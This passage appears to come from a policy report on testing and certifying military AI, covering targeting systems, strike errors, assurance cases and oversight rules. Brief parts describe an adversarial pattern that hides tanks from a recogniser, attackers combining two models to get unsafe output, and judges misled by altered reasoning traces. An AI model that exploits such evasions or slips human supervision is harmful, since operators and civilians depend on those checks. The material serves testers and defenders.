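Field exercises have also exposed failures in autonomous vehicles. *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI, Operational Challenges Highlight Risks* (Spredemann, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the company Anduril and the US Navy launched 30 AI drone boats, and all of them were left idling after their systems rejected their inputs. This is closer to one failure that stopped every boat than to 30 separate failures, because boats that run the same software and receive the same bad input will fail together.

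How the boats failed also matters. A boat that stops when it receives an input it can't interpret is less dangerous to its own side than one that guesses. Near an enemy, though, 30 motionless boats would be easy targets, and any plan that depended on them would fail. Testers should score such an event as a success for one safety rule and a complete failure of the mission.

Spredemann also reports that a mechanical failure during an August 2025 test of Anduril's Anvil, which is meant to stop hostile drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anvil uses AI, but the AI apparently didn't cause the failure. Buyers care about both kinds of failure, but researchers who want to know how reliable the AI is need to count them separately. Anduril called the reported incidents "a small handful of alleged setbacks" and argued that the purpose of testing is to find failures in controlled environments. The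 company is right about the purpose, but whether the setbacks are a small handful depends on how many trials went well, and a list of failures doesn't show that.

An accident Manson describes shows why testers should try switching between human and automatic control. A boat was towing an autonomous boat out to sea when the autonomous boat accidentally switched into its self-driving mode. The autonomous boat turned, threw the towing boat's captain into the water and headed towards the captain. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures. A test of the navigation software that began with the boat already in open water would not have included the tow, when the accident happened.

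Manson also reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones she studied. The Pentagon adapted Maven's models to spot Chinese warships, and they sometimes recognised a destroyer in demonstrations, including one for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in summer 2025. But the software was hard to fit to many kinds of drone, the algorithms arrived late, and some drone makers preferred their own algorithms. These flights were harder in one respect than the X-62A's mock dogfights, because the drones had to identify objects as well as fly.

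### The Patriot shootdowns

Combat shows how systems perform against real enemies, but nobody controls the conditions or keeps complete records for researchers. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. These shootdowns are unusual because an official task force studied what went wrong.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the Patriot batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, so their crews learned to trust whatever the system reported. The Defense Science Board task force found that crews could not challenge the sensor readings once the situation no longer matched the system's assumptions. This happened even though the Patriot did one narrow job and had been tested for decades.

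More tests of the same kind might not have helped, because a test run under normal assumptions doesn't show what happens when those assumptions fail. Testers have to break the assumptions on purpose, for example by flying a friendly aircraft whose identification signal doesn't work. They should then measure whether the crew can recognise the aircraft by other means before firing. Simply telling crews to trust the machine less would be risky, since the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake by disregarding correct information from their ship's computer. A crew needs a second source of information that doesn't fail along with the first.

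### Lavender in Gaza

The evidence on Israel's Lavender system is more disputed. According to an investigation by *+972 Magazine*, summarised by Kane and Chaudhry, Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and officers put its error rate at 10%. If they were right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each person. At that rate, one reviewer could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

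The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a system that identifies militants. The disagreement affects both how many errors there were and who is responsible for them. If the software only gathered records, the officers who drew conclusions from them made the mistakes.

The 10% figure is an estimate from officers, and it would be difficult to check even with full access. Anyone checking it would first have to decide whether "militant" includes a man who cooks for an armed group or left it years ago. A broad enough definition would lower the error rate without any change in whom the army attacked. They would then have to take a random sample of the names and research each person using sources the software hadn't used. The investigation is valuable evidence of how officers described their work, but neither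 it nor the army's denial can establish the system's accuracy.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. According to Project Maven, the program has since sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a day.

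Accounts differ about how much of this the AI did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day. Livingstone, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that the software produced hundreds of sets of coordinates. Manson writes that language models like Claude sped up the work that leads to a decision but did not find targets in pictures. Generating a target, ranking one that people had already found, and summarising a file about it are different tasks with different risks, so testers would have to specify which task each result covers.

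How much Maven sped up targeting is also uncertain. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed, which would put the earlier limit at about 100 targets a day. But Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that at the start of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which suggests that American forces managed several hundred targets a day then without Maven. The two comparisons probably use different baselines, and neither separates the effect of the software from the effect of having more missiles and aircraft ready.

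Advance planning probably also explains part of the first day's total. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, roughly a third of the number of targets hit on the first day. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the United States had spent decades compiling lists of fixed targets. A military with a long list and enough missiles can strike quickly at first even if it finds new targets slowly.

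The public record is much worse on accuracy than on speed. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the program, can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. The number of targets struck doesn't measure accuracy, because a strike on the wrong building also counts toward it.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, recorded at least 157 people killed and identified 123 of them as children aged 13 or younger. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base. Satellite pictures analysed by Amnesty International, which Livingstone cites, show that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016.

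According to the *New York Times*, a US military investigation preliminarily found within two weeks that the United States was responsible for the strike and had relied on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A *Washington Post* article in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) attributes the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

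Later reports suggest why the error went uncorrected. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings that officers should recheck old intelligence.

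The published evidence therefore points to outdated information and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who maintain the target lists. They said AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed target that planners had probably listed long before. Kane and Chaudhry reached much the same conclusion in August. A more accurate image recogniser would not have saved the school if the missiles went where planners sent them.

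AI may still have contributed indirectly. Albergotti's sources said that people would normally review a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers could ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but the sources didn't know whether anyone had asked. If Maven let commanders approve more targets in the same time, reviewers may have had less time for each one. According to Livingstone, Maven also drafts legal justifications for strikes. A justification drafted from an outdated entry could make the entry look better checked than it was. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it.

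The military had also reduced the staff who might have caught this error, though nobody has shown that they would have. Livingstone cites a *Politico* report that in February the Pentagon cut its centre for protecting civilians by about 90% and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

The Pentagon assigned its investigation of the school strike to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that usually follows such a strike. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon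 release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and found that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days later.

Testers could look for the same weakness elsewhere without waiting for the findings. They could take a copy of a target list, add 50 real buildings that have changed use, and run an exercise at the pace of the Iran campaign. They would then count how many of these buildings reach a commander for approval. This would test the databases, software and reviewers together and catch errors that separate tests would miss.

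### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine should be the best place to measure how well AI works on small drones. Manson expects Ukraine and Russia to produce about four million drones each in 2026, and some carry terminal guidance software. An operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight, so jamming its radio at that point no longer protects the target.

Reliable public measurements of automatic targeting are hard to find. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that it captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Matviyuk thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. His figure is an estimate, not a measurement, but it is more believable than a favorable one because it makes his company's technology look worse. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone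 companies that spoke to Livingstone's newspaper have a person make the final decision to strike.

Anyone comparing such figures needs to know what they count. Suppose the software locks on to 45% of the targets that operators select and hits 90% of the ones it locks on to. The company could truthfully advertise a 90% hit rate, but only about 40% of attempts would succeed. If the company also excludes drones that jamming or bad weather stopped before they got near a target, the advertised rate overstates a commander's likely success even more.

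A military could measure what terminal guidance adds with a simple experiment. For one type of drone on one part of the front, it would choose at random which drones fly with the guidance switched on, because operators might otherwise save it for the easiest or the hardest targets. It would then count every launch, including the drones that never arrive. If guidance raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, about 93 launches with guidance and 93 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Armies that use thousands of drones could collect that many results quickly.

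The United States has also tested early autonomous weapons in the region. Manson describes an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash. One jet ski washed up on the Turkish coast, but an outsider can't tell from that whether the AI failed, the enemy jammed it or the engine broke down.

### The case that AI has helped

The evidence that AI speeds up targeting is fairly strong, though the size of the speedup is uncertain. Central Command's leader says that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Manson reports that in Ukraine, Ukrainians sometimes acted to send a weapon to a target within seconds of Americans finding it. Speed matters most against targets that move. If a missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes, a headquarters that takes two hours to approve a strike will miss it, however accurate its analysts are.

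Manson told Hendrix that during the trial in Somalia, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. The discovery won over some doubters on Maven's own team, though Manson says that the system remained "extremely shonky for years after that". The example shows that the software can help an analyst, but finding out how often it does would also require counting its false alarms and the people it missed.

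Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab. Satellite pictures available before the strike showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in public business listings. Software could compare pictures of thousands of old targets every week, which people don't have time to do. This is a good argument for using AI to check target lists, but nobody has shown that the military's own software would have flagged the changes at the school among all the harmless changes at other sites.

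If software cuts an hour of paperwork to a minute, a commander can use the time saved to approve more targets or to have reviewers check the current one more thoroughly. The same tool could therefore endanger civilians or protect them, depending on the commander's orders. Testing the software alone won't show which will happen.

### Gaps in the combat record

The biggest gap in the public accounts of these cases is that none gives the number of comparable judgements the system made, which is needed to calculate an error rate. Two friendly aircraft shot down would be an error rate of 1% if the battery had tracked 200 aircraft, but 0.001% if it had tracked 200,000. The errors that become public are also not a random sample. A strike on a school draws attention from reporters and lawmakers, but a strike on an empty shed that the software mistook for a radar station may never become known.

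Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn how militaries use AI in combat. Bateman, who studies AI professionally and used to advise the Pentagon, admitted to being "really not sure exactly how AI is being used" in Iran. Most of what outsiders know comes from people with something at stake. Palantir and Anduril have products to sell, commanders want to defend their decisions, and unnamed officers may be protecting themselves or acting on grudges. Their accounts are most convincing when they go against the source's own interests or when documents support them.

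Even a complete list of errors wouldn't show whether AI made things better or worse, because that depends on what people would have done without it. At Minab, officers working from the same outdated list might have struck the same building without AI, or they might have struck fewer targets that day and never reached that one. The corps' comparison of Maven with its analysts is useful because both did the same task, but it didn't measure the speed or pressure of a real campaign.

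Militaries could fill some of these gaps with records they may already have. For each target, they need to record what the software proposed, which version it was, what information the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed. DOT&E's plan to build diagnostics into software could help with this. Analysts who played no part in the campaign could then examine a random sample of strikes, using both what was known at the time and evidence gathered afterwards.

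Such a study wouldn't have to be large. If about 10% of the strikes in the Iran campaign hit something other than what the planners intended, a sample of 400 strikes would be enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. By the zero-failure rule, 299 strikes without an error would rule out an error rate above 1%, but there could still be up to 130 mistakes in a campaign of 13,000 strikes.

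## Combining the evidence in the decision to field

No single kind of evidence settles whether a military should give an AI system to its troops. A proof may cover an altitude limit and nothing else, and a field trial covers one enemy's camouflage for one week in one valley. The official who has to decide receives results that different people gathered under different conditions, and needs to know whether together they justify a yes. The usual tool for this is the assurance case, which has three parts:

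- The claims state what must be true of the system for people to accept it.
- The evidence is what people have observed about the system.
- The argument explains why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in service.

Richard and colleagues worry most about a bad argument, because it is the hardest fault to see. A claim with no evidence is visibly unfinished, but one with a long test report looks complete, even if the claim is about a forest in winter and all the test photographs came from a desert.

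A good assurance case also lists the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. Someone may show that a claim is false by finding a tank that the recogniser always misses. The evidence may be worthless because the test photographs had leaked into the training data. Or the argument may fail because the analysts in the trial were rested and the ones at the front won't be. Whoever writes the case should say what they did about each doubt, and if they list none, they probably didn't search thoroughly.

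### A case for a target-recognition aid

Suppose a brigade wants software that runs on its drones and draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a tank. An analyst watches the video and decides what to report. The developer's top claim is that analysts who use the software will find more enemy tanks than they do now, without reporting lorries as tanks more often. Four sub-claims support it.

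| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The aid marks most tanks | 1,000 new pictures of tanks from the brigade's own sector | It marked 90% |
| Analysts still find tanks that have no box | An exercise at the real pace of work, with boxes removed from tanks at random | They found 60% of these tanks, against 70% of all tanks when working without the aid |
| Analysts reject false boxes | The same exercise, with boxes planted on lorries | They reported 0.8% of lorries as tanks, against 1% without the aid |
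| The brigade has the model that the testers tested | Records of the training data and a check of the installed file | No differences |

The argument connects these results to the top claim. If analysts accept every correct box, they find the 90% of tanks that the aid marks and 60% of the rest, or 96% in all. That is probably a little optimistic, since tanks that the aid misses may also be hard for people to see. But even if analysts found none of the tanks it misses, they would still find 90%, compared with 70% without the aid. The argument also needs reasons to believe that the exercise resembles the front. These might be that the testers used the brigade's own drones and analysts, in the same season, at the end of a night shift.

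Now for a serious doubt. The brigade loses drones every week, and an enemy who recovers one may be able to copy the model. A red team with a copy designs a roof pattern that the aid never marks. Analysts find only 60% of the tanks that carry it, so for these tanks the brigade does worse with the software than without it. If q is the share of tanks with the pattern, then

share of tanks found = 0.96(1 − q) + 0.60q,

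which drops below 70% once q passes about 72%.

This refutes the broad claim but still supports the narrower claim that, in this sector and season, analysts find more tanks with the aid than without it as long as fewer than half of the tanks carry a pattern that hides them. At one half they would still find 78%, which leaves some room for measurement errors. The brigade then needs continuing evidence about q. Each week, it could have two analysts watch a random sample of the footage without the aid and count the tanks that the aid missed.

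Under the narrower claim, analysts can still treat a box as a good reason to look at something, but they can no longer assume that a road without a box is empty. If the brigade had hoped to cut analysts by reviewing only the footage with boxes, it will have to keep them.

### Why the argument is weaker for agents

Richard and colleagues examined whether the usual tests can support such an argument for agentic systems. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They asked what each practice assumes about the system being tested, arrived at eight assumptions, and concluded that agents weaken every one.

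| What the usual tests assume | What an agent does |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | It makes up new actions from the tools it has |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses its own sources |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | It gains tools and helper agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Small early differences change every later step |
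| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Its parts exchange free text that nobody specified in advance |
| A person can supervise the system | It gets harder to predict and leaves less time to step in |

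An invented scenario shows how the first assumption fails. An agent that allocates forces proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. An ordinary test plan would class both proposals as "reassign a unit" and test only one. If the testers picked the maintenance unit, they would learn nothing about the proposal to move the screening unit, which could lose the battle.

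In another scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's map of nearby ships and aircraft. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent hands over its own inferences mixed with observations. This mixing affects what the agent does next, but no rule calls for a new test because nobody has installed new software.

Parts that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests. An attacker who combined the two got unsafe output 43% of the time.

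### Ten narrower claims

In place of a broad claim such as "this agent is safe to use in a headquarters", Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower ones. Three are about limits:

- People trust the agent only for a stated role in a stated context.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- A program checks high-consequence actions against written rules before the agent can carry them out.

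Three are about change:

- Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.
- They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was a sensible response to events.
- When someone corrects a mistake, the correction reaches everything that depended on it while it still matters.

The other four are about teams of agents:

- Testers have checked the whole team as well as its members, and can explain any differences.
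- They can observe and test the messages that agents send each other.
- They can trace a failure to where it began, and know how errors spread.
- They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

The rule-checking claim is the easiest of these to support, since the checker can be ordinary code that testers can attack and sometimes prove correct. Testers can support a claim about variation by running the agent many times from the same starting point. The claims about teams are the hardest to support. Seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a tester might not be able to tell whether the design made any difference.

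Checking whole plans is also hard because somebody has to read them. Developers often give this job to another language model. But Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend using AI judges to explore results and decide what people should look at, but not for certification.

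The public record could support narrow claims like these once the methods mature, but even together they would not establish the broad one. An agent might never exceed its permissions and still give a commander terrible advice. An official who fields it based on narrow claims should know that they are accepting the risk of failures those claims don't cover.

The biggest omission is human supervision. Richard and colleagues say that agents weaken the assumption of supervision, but they don't assess how to restore it. That assessment would require experiments with people, which were not among the practices they reviewed, and a stable measure of the agent's normal behavior. Yet human approval is the promise that governments make most often, and witnesses before Congress questioned it in September, as Oliverio reported.

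The study is also limited because Richard and colleagues tested no systems and inferred most of the weaknesses by comparing what agents do with what the documents describe. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The study is therefore a good guide to gaps in the public evidence, but it can't show that any particular system is unfit for use.

### What the American directive requires

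The main US rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic developmental and operational testing of all weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. They must also show that the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or requests the operator's input if it can't. For weapons with AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

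Autonomous weapons generally also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they must verify, among other things, that the tests covered realistic conditions, that operators can switch the weapon's functions on and off, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

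Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships in a similar way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

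These exemptions are reasonable in one respect, because there is no time to deliberate over each incoming missile. But an air-defence battery like the Patriot seems to fit the second exemption, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to pass their tests, so the quality of those tests matters even more.

The directive may not cover the brigade's recognition aid at all, because it doesn't apply to unarmed drones or to systems that aren't weapons. If the developer built the same software into a missile that an operator aims, the missile would be semi-autonomous and would need testing but no senior review. CSIS wants to close this gap by regulating targeting software as a weapon in its own right.

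The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation and policy, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it will last.

The directive sets no numerical thresholds. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds are set. That flexibility is sensible, since a jammer and a cruise missile shouldn't have to meet the same standard. But it also lets a programme choose its threshold after seeing the results, so developers should have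 to put the number in writing before the test begins.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They cover AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so they also apply to recognition aids and planning agents. That is an advantage over the American directive, since much of the danger now comes from software that gives advice.

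Its standard for human involvement is just as vague. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes it as "appropriate human oversight", while the American directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because anyone can claim to have met either standard, an assurance case has to define it in testable terms, such as "reviewers working at the planned pace catch at least 80% of planted errors".

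### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The White House signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which made the new version due on 3 September. The Pentagon must then review it every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new version by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed the deadline or issued the update quietly, or what any update changed. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum on the same timetable, so some of the new rules may never become public.

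The last revision of the 2012 directive made relatively modest changes. Before its release, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the original's "fundamental approach" "remains sound". This revision could change more. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

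In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also worried that an accident might lead an ally to restrict American bases or flights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

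NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the 2023 directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires tests but leaves the methods to other offices. The White House has separately ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days of the memorandum, and these may matter more than the directive. The changes to look for in the directive are to whether it covers targeting software and to how much a developer can alter a weapon before it needs a new review.

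### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to assurance cases is that they can become paperwork that confirms what its authors already believe, which has happened before with fatal results.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The year before, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case that deals only with safety), which was supposed to find this kind of danger.

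In 2009, an independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Those who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems presented the job as finished even though it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

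The same thing could happen with AI, with "it came top of the benchmark" or "an officer approves every target" taking the place of "it has flown for 30 years". AI may be the harder case, because a model can change every month, while the Nimrod's fuel pipes stayed where they were. A developer who wants to sell a product and a commander who wants to use it also both have reason to prefer a reassuring document to a worrying one.

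This shows that the existence of an assurance case is no evidence of safety, and that somebody has to look for flaws in it. It doesn't show that assurance cases are useless, or that they are harmful because a bad one creates confidence nobody would otherwise have. Without a safety case, the Nimrod would still have had the pipe, and officials would still have believed that the aircraft was safe.

### Making a case harder to fake

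Independent review can help, but independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser. Reviewers also need access to the raw results, enough time, and an incentive to find faults. Planting errors would work here too, as a test of the reviewers. An official could insert ten flaws, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data, into a copy of an assurance case and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only two, their approval of the real case is very weak evidence that it is sound.

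The safety case should also list its unresolved doubts on the first page. The Nimrod's open hazards were recorded, but the people who accepted the work didn't realise how many there were. For the brigade's aid, the first page might read: "The aid can miss every tank that carries a certain pattern. We don't know whether the enemy has found it." An official can understand that without reading 300 pages. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written in-house. Those changes would also answer some of the complaints that safety cases slow everything down.

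Assurance cases also need expiry conditions, because their evidence goes out of date. The case for the aid could expire after six months, at the first snow, when the brigade fits a new camera, or when the weekly samples suggest that half of the tanks are hidden from the software. Whoever writes the case has to decide in advance what happens then. If the only choices are to switch off a useful tool in the middle of a battle or to extend the case, commanders will extend it. It would be better to prepare a fallback, such as using the aid only to suggest where analysts look first.

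Updates need a similar rule. The Department of Defense requires tests of changes made after a weapon's initial operational test, to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A developer who retrains a model every month could make 12 changes in a year, none of them substantial, and end up with a very different weapon. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the officials approved, not just with last month's.

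Richard and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a fielded agent has changed. Testers keep a frozen copy of the certified system, including its original memory, and occasionally give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded system has received. If the two behave differently, the fielded system has changed, even if its version number hasn't. Richard and colleagues also borrow an idea from medical regulators, who can approve a limited range of future changes in advance so that a manufacturer doesn't need fresh permission for each one. Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a new test. Too low a threshold would overload testers, since each version can need many fresh trials, but one set too high would make the rule pointless.

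### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some doubts will remain however good the case is, and someone has to decide whether to accept them. Richard and colleagues separate this decision from testing and evaluation. The decision also depends on military need, cost and time, and someone outside the test organisation usually makes it. This separation is sensible, because a tester who also had to worry that a shortage of drones could lose the war might be tempted to read the results generously.

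The three officials accept the risk of an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, or the deputy secretary does by granting a waiver. Decisions on exempt weapons go through the normal buying process. Directive 3000.09 does not name anyone to accept the risk of software that only gives advice, so that risk tends to fall on whichever officer is on duty when something goes wrong.

Commanders take on some of the risk too. The Department of Defense requires them to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. A commander who uses a weapon in snow when it was tested only in summer is no longer relying on the evidence the officials saw. Commanders can follow this rule only if they know the operating envelope, so the case should state it in language plain enough for them to use when tired.

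Soldiers and civilians near the target are the most exposed to the risk, but they don't get to accept or refuse it. This is true of every weapon, but it is still a good reason to make a named person responsible for each open doubt and set a date by which that person has to resolve it or withdraw the system. An official who may later have to explain to a family why a known problem seemed acceptable will probably read the first page carefully.

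### Whether beating people is enough

A popular standard for deciding whether a system is good enough is that it should do better than the people it replaces. There are good reasons for this standard. People make terrible mistakes in war, and a military that waits for perfect software will go on making them in the meantime. The brigade's top claim used this standard.

The relevant comparison is between how well analysts do with the software and how well they do without it. Maven was less accurate than the 18th Airborne Corps' analysts, but an army can use both. If a brigade has nobody to watch nine-tenths of its video, it will find nothing in that video without software, so even a mediocre recogniser would help.

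A lower error rate can still mean more errors. Suppose a headquarters picks 100 targets a day and gets 5% of them wrong. With new software it picks 1,000 a day and gets 2% wrong. The software is more accurate than the staff were, but the number of wrong targets has risen from 5 a day to 20. The extra 885 correct targets a day might justify this if the headquarters urgently needed them, but not if it picked them only because the software made it possible.

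Averages also don't show how errors are spread over time. Suppose 100 analysts each check one target a day and are wrong 1% of the time. On most days, at least one of them will make a mistake. Now suppose 100 copies of one model do the same work and make no mistakes for 99 days, then get all 100 targets wrong on a day the enemy chooses, because the enemy has found a pattern that fools every copy. Their average error rate is also 1%.

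So outperforming people is a fair standard for software like the brigade's, where an analyst looks at each box before anything happens, but it is too weak for software that picks targets quickly or fires on its own. For that kind of software, the assurance case should include an estimate of how many wrong strikes to expect each month at the planned pace of use and, separately, a limit on the damage that one shared failure could do. The limit could be as simple as a cap on how many weapons running the same software version a commander can launch before someone checks where the first few landed.

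## Who does the testing, and with what capacity

An official can ask for an assurance case, but somebody has to gather the evidence for it. The brigade's recognition aid needed 1,000 new pictures of tanks, an exercise at the real pace of work, a red team with a copy of the model, and people who were free to report bad news. To do this for every system it fields, a military needs seven things:

- staff who understand machine learning and hold security clearances
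- test data that resemble the front and that the developer has never seen
- computers that are allowed to hold secret data and powerful models
- ranges where testers can jam radios and fly drones
- methods, meaning agreed procedures for running a test and judging the results
- independence from the people who gain when a system passes
- authority to delay or withdraw a system that fails

Testing requires engineers with security clearances, data from the field and the authority to delay a system, and a shortage of one can waste the others. Cleared engineers who have no pictures from the front will test on whatever pictures they have, which may not match conditions there. A team that finds a serious fault but can't delay the system can only report it.

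Most of the public evidence about American capacity comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

### The operational test office after the 2025 cut

In the United States, companies and the Pentagon's programme offices do much of the developmental testing, and the military services have their own operational testers. DOT&E, the independent test office, oversees the operational testers and by law approves the operational test plans of major programmes. However, other officials decide what to buy, so DOT&E can't stop a programme, though a critical report can embarrass the people running it.

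In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of those posts were filled, and that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. The office later got some posts back, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June, counts 45 in January 2026. The audit also shows that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025.

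The office had about 2.1 programmes per authorised post before the cut and 3.8 after it, even though it had dropped a third of the programmes. This is a rough measure, since not everyone in the office reviews programmes. Some programmes left the list for good reasons, such as finishing their tests, but the office dropped others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

The gap is widest for the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that lets programmes skip many of the usual steps. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports GAO's finding that DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. The services still test their own equipment, so the other 95 or so may have been tested, but DOT&E isn't checking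 whether those tests were hard enough. Some DOT&E staff warned GAO that the services could use fast tracks to avoid tests that the law requires. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to put these programmes explicitly under DOT&E's oversight.

The cut also removed knowledge. The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given programmes outside their expertise, and they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. This gap matters because a drone's main weakness is its radio link. The reorganisation abolished the directorate for emerging technologies, but by January the cyber testers were back to nine of their previous ten posts.

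GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. It didn't identify a case where this had happened, but that is weak reassurance because a testing office with fewer people finds fewer faults.

### Test rules written for slower weapons

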